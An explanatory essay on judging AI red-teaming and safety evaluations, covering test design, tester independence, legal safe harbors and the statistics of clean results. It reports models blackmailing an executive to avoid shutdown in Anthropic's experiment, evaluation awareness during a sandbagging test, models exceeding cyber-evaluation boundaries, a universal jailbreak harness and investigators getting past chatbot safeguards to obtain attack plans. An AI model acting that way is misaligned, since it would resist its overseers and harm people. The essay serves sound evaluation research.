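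Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union agree that evaluators should specify why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring before they build or run anything. This advice appears in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers automated tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red teaming. The organizers of a public red-teaming event can still apply the same principle.

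A reader can't tell from a model's name alone what system the testers attacked. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports specify the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and its harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of a task and recover from mistakes. Two products can use the same model but differ in everything else on this list, so a jailbreak that fails on one may work on the other.

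The safeguards need particular attention because testers sometimes attack a version that the public never gets. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure what the model can do. Such a test shows how dangerous the model would be if someone got past its safeguards, but not how hard that would be.

CSET (2025), writing after a workshop on AI testing, suggests that a test of safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. Suppose testers ask a model 100 dangerous questions and get four useful answers. If the unguarded version gives 80, the safeguards are blocking most of the useful answers. If it gives five, the model mostly lacks the knowledge to answer, and the safeguards have hardly been tested. The developer could announce the same 4 percent either way, but in the second case a more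 knowledgeable successor with the same safeguards might be much more dangerous.

### The attacker and the failing result

Readers can use a test's threat model to see which attackers a good result should reassure them about. According to OpenAI's playbook, the British institute's expert red teamers tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. They then built a custom harness that inserted the method into each conversation and kept it working even after the safeguards had blocked a request. A conference visitor with an hour to spare would be unlikely to build such a harness, so a test by visitors would understate the risk from experts.

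Testers can also have too large a budget. OpenAI warns that this can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. So the testers' resources should match those of the attacker the developer is worried about.

The organizers should also say what result would count as failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) did this by offering $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The program covered only the version in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. An outsider can tell from these terms what would count as a successful attack, but not what OpenAI would do after one, which would take a separate commitment.

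A failed test can change more of a developer's decisions if it happens before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against safety filters that the company had not yet released. A developer that learns of a serious flaw at that stage can still hold the filters back, rather than having to fix a product that people are already using.

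Organizers should settle these things beforehand because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who chooses the standard after seeing it. A developer that sees its filter fail 3 percent of the time can decide that 5 percent was always the limit. Publishing a dated plan or filing a copy with an outside body makes this harder. Organizers may still have good reason to change the rules along the way, as the judges did at DEF CON in 2024, but they should record what they changed and why.

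Exploratory red teaming is a partial exception, because testers looking for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of cannot set a pass mark for each one. The organizers can still commit in advance to a procedure that covers, for example, who will read the findings, how soon they will respond and who has the authority to act.

### What Feffer and colleagues found in 2024

Few of the early exercises met these standards. The study by Feffer and colleagues, which supplied the charge of security theater, is the best record of what organizers were disclosing when public red teaming took off. The researchers searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and analyzed six:

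- Microsoft's red teaming of Bing Chat
- OpenAI's of GPT-4
- DeepMind's of Gopher, an early language model
- Anthropic's of Claude 1
- Anthropic's of Claude 2
- the 2023 DEF CON event.

For each case, Feffer and colleagues asked how the organizers defined red teaming, what they tested, which risks they considered, who did the testing and what resulted. They applied the same questions to the research literature, classifying 104 papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would rule out, such as leaking private data. A longer version of the study adds a workshop with experts from research, industry and policy.

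All six exercises uncovered problematic behavior, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None led the developer to withhold the model. Developers published specific examples of the harmful behavior from only three of the exercises. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks from its work on Claude 1, while OpenAI and DeepMind published only examples. Developers often didn't report how they had dealt with the problems, so the researchers found it hard to tell whether the fixes were adequate.

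Testers' time also varied widely. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers described red teaming lasting six or seven months before release. Crowd members tended to choose risks they could attack quickly, so harder ones might go untested. Experts had more time and sometimes got a version of the model without its safeguards.

The study shows that, in early 2024, an outsider could not find in the public record a release that one of these red-teaming exercises had prevented. But the researchers could find only exercises that someone had made public, and a company that abandoned a model because of its red team's findings would have little reason to publish a report about it. Their method would therefore tend to miss cases in which red teaming stopped a release. The DEF CON event was also not set up to inform a release decision.

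Relying on public information also means missing any unannounced fixes. None of the developers gave a complete figure for what its red teaming cost.

### The question bank

The questions that Feffer and colleagues propose for organizers can also help someone judge a test. Organizers should answer most of them before the test. They should identify the model's version, existing safeguards and stage of development. They should say whether they want to illustrate a few flaws, search for a wide range of them or measure one specific risk, and explain why they chose that risk over others. They should also set a threshold of acceptable risk and criteria for success, and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the exercise. Organizers should also explain how they selected the red team's members, how many come from outside the company, what expertise they have, what they might overlook, and what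 incentives they have to take part.

During the test, the main question is whether the testers' resources realistically match an attacker's. Organizers should record the time limit, available computing power, instructions, kind of access and permitted methods. If testers use automated tools, including other AI models, organizers should state which ones and why.

After the exercise, organizers should say what reports they produced, who may read them, and why they withheld or delayed anything. They should also state what the exercise cost and how well it met the criteria they set at the start. The last questions are what repairs the developer proposes, how it will check that they work, who is in charge of making them, and who will hold that person to account.

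The list has some weaknesses as a tool for judging tests. It doesn't rank the questions, so an organizer could answer thirty easy ones at length and skip the two that matter. It has no direct question about which decision the results could change, or about whether a tester risks punishment for an unwelcome finding. The researchers describe it as a starting point and leave its evaluation to later work. If a judge has time for only a few questions, the ones about the threshold of acceptable risk and the person in charge of repairs are probably the best choices, because an organizer cannot easily answer either with generalities.

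### What had changed by 2026

Practice has improved most in how some organizers specify their tests. OpenAI's biological bounty had a named system, a pass mark and a set reward, which is far more precise than a general search for "harmful" behavior. OpenAI, whose own models are under test, now recommends that outside evaluators state the exact claim they are testing and the budget they used, and explain how they checked that the result was valid. These recommendations cover a good part of the question bank.

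There is also some evidence that test results have led to repairs. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits testing by the American and British government institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems. This is the developer's own account, but companies rarely gave outside testers even this much credit in the cases Feffer and colleagues examined.

AI companies seem to be disclosing less about their models overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may reflect new indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5, so the added companies do not explain all of it. Companies often published risk evaluation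 results without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

Someone judging AI safety tests in 2026 may therefore find a well-specified challenge from a company that discloses little else about its safety testing. The challenge deserves credit, but only for the system and risk it covers.

### Who chooses and pays the testers

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the 2023 DEF CON challenges, complaining at a workshop on outside evaluation that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Bringing in outsiders solves only part of this problem if the company chooses them, pays them and decides whether to invite them back. Feffer and colleagues write that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its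 conflicting interests, while an external team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

Developers see outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and third parties may confirm or add to their work "where appropriate." This is a reasonable way to get expert help, but it lets the company decide when outside scrutiny is appropriate.

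Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Forum would help to start. Testers would then rely less on any one developer, but they would still rely on the industry, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the fund. Someone judging a single event can more simply ask whether the testers' fee depends on what they find and whether anyone other than the developer chose them. A bounty gives people a good incentive to break the system, but it pays nothing for the careful work of showing that an attack fails. A fixed fee covers that work too, though a tester who hopes for another contract may not want to embarrass the client.

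A company can also select testers too narrowly. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes OpenAI's biological bounty because participants had to apply, show relevant experience and sign a nondisclosure agreement. There are good reasons for secrecy when a successful attack produces instructions for making a biological weapon. OpenAI has since turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The higher reward may well attract better attackers, but the more private a program becomes, the more outsiders have to rely on the company to learn whether anyone succeeded.

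### What testers can see, and for how long

*Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends that outside testers have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Access is often the weakest of these. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically get only the public programming interface, so they can send prompts and read replies but can't examine the training data or the model's code.

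Testers can show that a failure exists by prompting the system, but when no failure occurs, they often can't tell what prevented it. A refusal may come from the model, a filter on the user's request or the website used to access the model. The developer may also update the system during the test. If testers get a version without safeguards, they can measure what information the model can provide. Access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets them run a fixed copy on their own machines and study how it works inside, and the developer can't stop them by suspending an account.

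Internal records can change the meaning of a result by revealing what the answers alone do not. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, examined whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, which means deliberately do badly on a test. The testers gave the model reason to think that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities, and it still answered correctly. OpenAI had also given Apollo the model's reasoning traces, records of the intermediate steps it writes before answering. In 52 percent of the samples, the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, so its correct answers are weaker evidence that it won't sandbag than they would be without these signs.

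Giving testers deeper access also has risks. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. A developer can reasonably restrict who gets a model without safeguards and under what conditions, but it should then limit what it claims based on tests by people who never had that access.

For tests of AI agents, the computing budget now matters as much as the hours testers spend. When the British institute raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the highest budget. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have made the models look considerably less capable. A small budget may also make automated attacks on a safeguard look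 less effective than they could be, so an announcement that gives the number of testers but not their budget leaves out important information.

### Whether testers risk their accounts or a lawsuit

Participants in an organized event usually have permission to attack the system, but someone who wants to repeat an attack a month later to see whether the developer fixed the flaw may not. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of service generally prohibited the kinds of prompts safety researchers need. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how its image generator reproduced existing work, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars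 in lost subscriptions.

Much of this evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, and they withhold most details to protect people's identities. The evidence doesn't show how common suspensions were. The researchers also note that they could not hear from people who were too afraid to start such research, which would make the problem look smaller than it is.

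Researchers also face legal risks in the United States. A company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop notes. But that policy does not stop a company from suing, and getting a chatbot to produce hate speech may not count as security research.

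Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules, which would typically require reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. The second is a technical safe harbor, a promise not to penalize researchers' accounts, with an appeals process for mistakes. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers so that companies don't simply pick the ones they like.

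One objection to both promises is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer this well for the legal promise, because it protects only people whose conduct turns out to have followed the rules, so a criminal gains nothing by claiming it. The objection is stronger against the technical promise. If an account stays open while someone extracts dangerous instructions, a later review can't take them back, so a company has good reason to check people before making that promise. It has much less excuse for refusing the legal promise, which gives nobody additional access.

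Even protected testers need a way to report what they find. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies varied greatly in how they handled disclosures and whether they replied. Some researchers shared flaws only with close colleagues. By 2025, Wan and colleagues were scoring developers separately on whether they disclosed a policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators and whether they clearly defined a way for outsiders to report flaws. Having both is useful because outsiders try things that a company's own staff don't think of, but the company can act on a flaw only if somebody reports it to the right people with enough evidence to reproduce it.

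Developers now offer more than they did in 2024, though less than Longpre and colleagues asked for. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* summarizes the original finding that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, but the safe harbor's exact scope remained unclear.

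In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, introduced standard wording that any developer can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and exempts that research from conflicting terms of service. The statement's definition of such research covers unintended outcomes as well as security holes, which closes the biggest gap in the older policies. The statement contains no explicit promise to restore a suspended account, and it binds only the organizations that adopt it.

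Anthropic promises in its security bounty policy of May 2026 not to sue people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith, but the company decides who qualifies. The program excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which Anthropic invites people to report to a separate email address. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty program that pays for safety flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns. Anyone who wants to jailbreak a model without an invitation should check the current terms before assuming that either company's protection applies.

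### Rewriting a vague announcement

If a company announces that "experts will stress-test our model before launch," the test can't fail, because the company can truthfully report afterwards that experts stress-tested the model, whatever they found.

Now suppose the product is an assistant that will read customers' email, and the main worry is that a criminal will send a message containing hidden instructions that make the assistant forward private documents. The company could announce this instead:

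> Before we let version 3.2 of our assistant read customers' email, eight testers chosen by a university will spend four weeks trying to write a message that makes it send a private document to an outside address. They will attack the version we plan to release, with every safeguard on, and a second copy with the safeguards off. We will pay each tester the same fee whatever they find, and cover computing costs up to $20,000. The assistant fails the test if any one message works against the guarded version in at least 3 of 100 fresh attempts. If it fails, we will not switch on the feature until the same testers have attacked our fix and the fixed version has passed the same test. We will not suspend or sue testers who follow the published rules, and they may publish their findings 90 days after reporting them. The university has held a dated copy of this plan since March 1.

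The company has now said what it will do after a bad result, and customers can check whether it does. The testers have no financial reason to go easy on the assistant or to exaggerate a flaw. Testing the copy without safeguards will show whether the safeguards are stopping attacks or the assistant would have ignored the hidden instructions anyway.

How often an attack must succeed for the system to fail the test depends on the threat model. OpenAI's 50 percent threshold may be sensible for deciding which reports earn a bounty, but it would be far too lenient here. A criminal can send the same message to 10,000 customers at almost no cost, and if it works 3 percent of the time, about 300 of them lose a document. The company might reasonably accept a higher success rate for an attack that someone could try only once.

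The new announcement also covers much less than the old one seemed to. A pass would not show whether the system gives bad medical advice, is biased or helps people build weapons. A marketing department might prefer the original because it sounds broader. A company that also worries about those risks can write a separate test for each, specifying the attacker and what result would count as a failure.

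## Working out what the results can prove

Suppose none of the eight testers gets the email assistant to send out a private document. The company can be more confident in the assistant, but it can't be sure. The assistant may be hard to fool, or the testers may have missed a message that would have fooled it. One message that worked repeatedly would have proved that the assistant can fail.

In a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force, James Anderson discussed the "tiger teams" that organizations used to try to break into their own systems. He warned that a team's failure to get in did not prove a system secure. If nobody wins a prize contest to break a system, that does not prove the system secure either.

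This asymmetry applies to whether a failure is possible at all. Many decisions depend instead on how often a model fails, and a clean result can be strong evidence that failures are rare if the testers made enough attempts and were skilled enough to cause a failure where one was possible.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances on the next. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials in a row, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049.

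When a test produces no failures, statisticians often report the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of that result. This rate, called the 95 percent upper bound, is about 3/n for n trials, so it is about 1 percent after 300 trials and 0.1 percent after 3,000.

At DEF CON in 2023, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on the success rate. But those attempts were spread across eight models. If each model received about 72, the upper bound for any one model is about 4 percent, and it applies only to that trick.

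A second way to read a clean result is to compare how probable it is under two hypotheses. The ratio of those probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. A model that never fails is certain to pass all 300 trials, while a model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 0.049 probability of passing them all. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 20 to 1 in favor of the model that never fails. Someone who began with even odds between the two hypotheses should now be about 95 percent sure that the model never fails.

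The same 300 trials provide almost no evidence about a rarer failure. A model that fails 0.01 percent of the time has a 0.97 probability of passing all of them, so a clean result favors "never fails" by only about 1.03 to 1, which moves even odds to roughly 51 to 49. A failure rate that low can still matter, because a chatbot asked for dangerous help a million times a month would give about 100 dangerous answers.

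This arithmetic also shows a weakness in the email assistant's pass mark. The assistant was to fail if any message worked in at least 3 of 100 fresh attempts. But a message that works 3 percent of the time will succeed at most twice in about 42 percent of such runs, and the assistant would then pass. If the company failed the assistant for even one success in 100, it would catch such a message about 95 percent of the time. It would also fail the assistant about 63 percent of the time over a message that works only 1 percent of the time, which may be too strict.

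### The evidential ceiling

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) uses this kind of arithmetic to derive a limit on what a test can establish. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. Results that suggest safety have one ceiling, and results that suggest danger have another. Relabeling or reformatting the results cannot raise either ceiling, because it adds no information.

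Kaur compares a given failure rate with half that rate, because safety reports most often claim to have cut failures by half. These two rates are harder to tell apart than a given rate and zero. If a model answers none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, that result is nearly 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, and about 1.03 times as likely at 0.005 percent as at 0.01 percent.

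For common harms, then, a benchmark of modest size can do useful work. Kaur gives these numbers of clean trials:

| Failure rate in question | Trials to bring the 95 percent upper bound down to it | Trials to double the odds that the true rate is half as high | Trials to multiply those odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
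| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The right column to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is safe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last column.

If a test is limited to 100,000 trials, even a perfect score cannot double the odds when the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that the rate for help with biological or chemical weapons is that low, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured. But if it is, a larger benchmark would waste money, and the developer should look for another kind of evidence. A more sensitive scoring rule might also help. If judges count borderline answers as failures, the failure rate rises and the test needs fewer trials.

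Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a failure rate above about 1 in 750, a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure, which seems to contradict the asymmetry. A model with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5 percent rate should fail two or three times. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favors the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. Only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent do the two results favor different rates and the clean result provide stronger evidence. Whatever the rate, a single reproduced failure still rules out the claim that the model never fails.

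### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur also checked eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to lower the upper bound to 1 percent, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 percent. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score on AdvBench 59 percent of the time and on the smaller StrongREJECT 73 percent of the time.

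The suites do worse at comparing two models. If one model fails 1 percent of the time and another 0.5 percent, AdvBench has a 23 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the largest suite has a 59 percent chance. Reaching an 80 percent chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. So if both models rarely fail and a company says its new model beat the old one on a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, the difference may well be luck.

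The audit involves less measurement than the word suggests, because Kaur assumed the failure rates and used only each suite's size. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much. Kaur acknowledges these limits, and the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, because no plausible adjustment would make a few hundred prompts enough to reliably detect a failure that happens once in 10,000.

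Even a large test needs representative prompts, because the upper bound holds only for prompts like those tested. Kaur found that the requests in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, differ a good deal from 9,089 real user queries. Those queries reflect ordinary use. Attackers' real messages might resemble the benchmarks more closely, but there is no large public collection of such messages to compare them with.

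Readers often don't have the numbers to do even the simple calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### When a hundred attempts count as one

All these formulas assume independent trials. Benchmark prompts are often not fully independent, because their writers produce many versions of the same request. If prompts come in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

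A similar problem arises when a test samples several responses per prompt but reports only the number of prompts that drew a harmful one. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The share of responses that were harmful matters because users receive responses, but readers can't work it out from the card.

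A skilled human attacker violates the assumption much more seriously. The attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next message, so the chance of success varies between attempts. If the attacker starts with a wrong idea of how the safeguards work, a hundred attempts may all fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different person who knows nothing about the first.

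By this standard, the email assistant faced at most eight trials, and fewer if the testers shared notes. The 3/n shortcut is rough for numbers this small, but with no successful break-ins, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 31 percent on the chance that the next tester of the same kind would break in. An announcement that "experts made 10,000 attempts without success" would be true but would make the evidence sound far better than it is.

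One good red-teaming campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an expert team breaks an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

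The team's success rate against unsafe systems is not enough to show what its failure to break a system means. If the team also "breaks" 85 percent of acceptable systems, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as successes, its failure raises the odds that a system is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. To interpret a team's failure, the organizers can have it attack a system they know to be vulnerable. Kaur calls this a positive control, and writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A company that announces a clean result from outside experts could add a sentence on how those experts did against a system with a known vulnerability.

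### Models that recognize a test

Newer models can often tell that someone is testing them, as GPT-5.5 apparently did in about half of Apollo Research's samples. If a model behaves well whenever it notices a test, its good answers all have the same cause, so the trials are not independent and another thousand questions add little evidence. Suppose a model fails 1 percent of the time in ordinary use, but has a 20 percent chance of recognizing the whole test and behaving perfectly throughout. Its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is then about 24 percent, rather than 5 percent. A clean result therefore favors a model that never fails over the model described here by about 4 to 1, instead of 20 to 1. More trials could not raise the ratio above 5 to 1, because the second model would still have at least a 20 percent chance of passing.

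A positive control doesn't solve the problem of a model recognizing the test. Kaur notes that if the target model recognizes the test and the reference model does not, the testers' success against the reference will make the clean result look stronger than it is. Testers can do better by making the test resemble ordinary use, or by getting access to the model's reasoning traces and reporting how often it mentions a test there. If a developer reports a clean result without taking either step, readers should discount it, although nobody yet has a good way to calculate by how much.

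### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

The most widely repeated figure from a public test is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better. They find that many comparisons are between different quantities or rely on measurements that don't capture what they are meant to. *Red Teaming*, a 2024 abstract that makes the same case, concludes that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

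A difference in the number of tries allowed can by itself make two test results impossible to compare directly. Suppose two testers use the same attack on the same model, and the attack works 1 percent of the time. A tester who tries it once on each forbidden request will report a success rate of about 1 percent. A tester who tries it 100 times on each request, and counts the request as a success if any try works, will report about 63 percent.

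In three recent tests of whether chatbots will help plan violence, the counts differed widely. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got usable attack information from all four chatbot platforms it tested (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). Three in five AI models failed a test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that eight of ten leading chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, according to the security association ASIS.

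GAO's investigators kept going after a platform refused and counted what they eventually obtained, while the Center counted individual responses and then reported how many chatbots helped in more than half of them. These results therefore shouldn't be read as failure rates of 100, 60 and 80 percent. Claude was one of the four platforms that gave GAO usable information, but in the Center's test it refused more often than it helped, and it discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses. Both results can be right, because a model that usually refuses may still help a user who keeps trying.

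A fair comparison requires the same testers to give each system the same requests, with the same number of tries and the same scoring rule. It also requires enough requests to distinguish a real difference from chance. Two public events a year apart almost never meet these conditions. If the success rate of attacks on a company's model falls from 12 percent at one contest to 4 percent at the next, the model may have improved, or the second crowd may have been less skilled.

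### What people could do without the model

A dangerous output doesn't by itself prove that a model increases the risk of harm, because the same material may be in a library. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues at MIT (2026) argue that safety research should measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than with the tools they already have. They complain that red teamers normally stop once harmful content appears. Red-team reports rarely include a baseline, such as what motivated people can do with an ordinary web search, so they don't measure uplift.

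They recommend comparing at least three conditions: people working without AI but with search engines and other common resources, the model working alone, and people working with the model through the interface the public gets. Without the model-only condition, researchers couldn't tell whether the people had contributed anything or just passed along the model's answer.

The main measure is the uplift ratio, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If 10 of 100 people complete a task with a search engine alone and 30 of 100 complete it with a search engine and the model, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

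When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked, which calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small study, this warning could easily be false. If 20 people try a task without AI and all of them fail, the upper bound on their success rate is still about 14 percent, so the true uplift might be modest. The ratio also doesn't show the scale of the danger, since it is 5 whether success rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent or from 15 to 75 percent. Researchers should therefore publish both success rates along with the ratio.

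A small study that finds no statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the model gives no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold one. To claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to show that any uplift is below a limit they set beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues judge that existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, lack control groups or use methods too different to compare.

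An uplift study is hard to run, and few public events could include one. For ethical reasons, participants must work on a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, and success at the safe task may not predict success at the dangerous one. A large study can also take months, and the developer may replace the model before it ends. But any organizer who announces that a chatbot gave dangerous advice can at least have someone competent spend a day looking for the same advice with a search engine, and report what they found.

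### Demonstrations meant to alarm

Test results publicized to show that AI is dangerous need the same checks as a company's reassurances. The best-known example is Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, which put 16 models in charge of the email at a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown in 96 percent of their runs.

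The experiment is strong evidence that models can behave this way. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and published their prompts and code, so anyone could repeat it. In control runs where the model faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict over its goals, it did not resort to blackmail.

The 96 percent figure is a poor guide to behavior outside the scenario. A hundred runs of one story give a precise rate for that story, but they amount to a single trial of how models behave in offices generally. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few ways to protect its goals other than blackmail, and said it knew of no such case in real use. A newspaper reader who concluded from this accurate figure that Claude blackmails people 96 percent of the time would be mistaken.

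Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These figures suggest that recognizing a test made this model behave better, whereas critics of such experiments often suspect that the model is playing along with an obvious fiction. However, what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behavior.

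*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the wider field of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that those scientists attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. In one famous case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim, then concluded from videotapes that Nim had mostly been responding to the teachers' prompting.

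The charge of relying on anecdotes is the easiest to answer. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do something, and Anthropic also reported rates and controls. The charge of attributing human traits is harder to dismiss. The blackmail experiment shows what the model wrote under certain conditions, but not whether it wanted to survive or was just continuing a story whose details all pointed toward blackmail, much as Nim may have followed the teachers' cues. The difference may not matter much to a company about to give a model access to its email, since the threatening message would do the same damage either way. But it matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do when nobody has arranged the cues.

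### GAO's covert tests

GAO's investigation came closer to ordinary misuse because the investigators used the chatbots the public uses. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the investigation, and GAO released its report on November 18, 2026. That spring, investigators randomly assigned Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini to one of two scenarios, an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or suspending the account. The investigators got around them with common methods and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours.

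Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result*, a checklist written in response to early news of the tests, objects that nobody knew the prompts, the scoring criteria, who had judged the plans viable or whether anyone had repeated the tests. The published accounts answer some of these questions. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), which also reports that the investigators tested each platform only once. GAO redacted specific results and details of the models to prevent misuse, and did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

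Those omissions are defensible, but they prevent outsiders from using this report to rank the four companies or rerun the tests. Because experts checked the plans, the tests show convincingly that the safeguards on all four platforms could fail seriously. If the four campaigns were independent and equally likely to succeed, four successes out of four would put the 95 percent lower bound on their success rate at about 47 percent. That figure is rough because the same investigators may have carried their skills from one platform to the next, but it makes the result hard to dismiss as a fluke.

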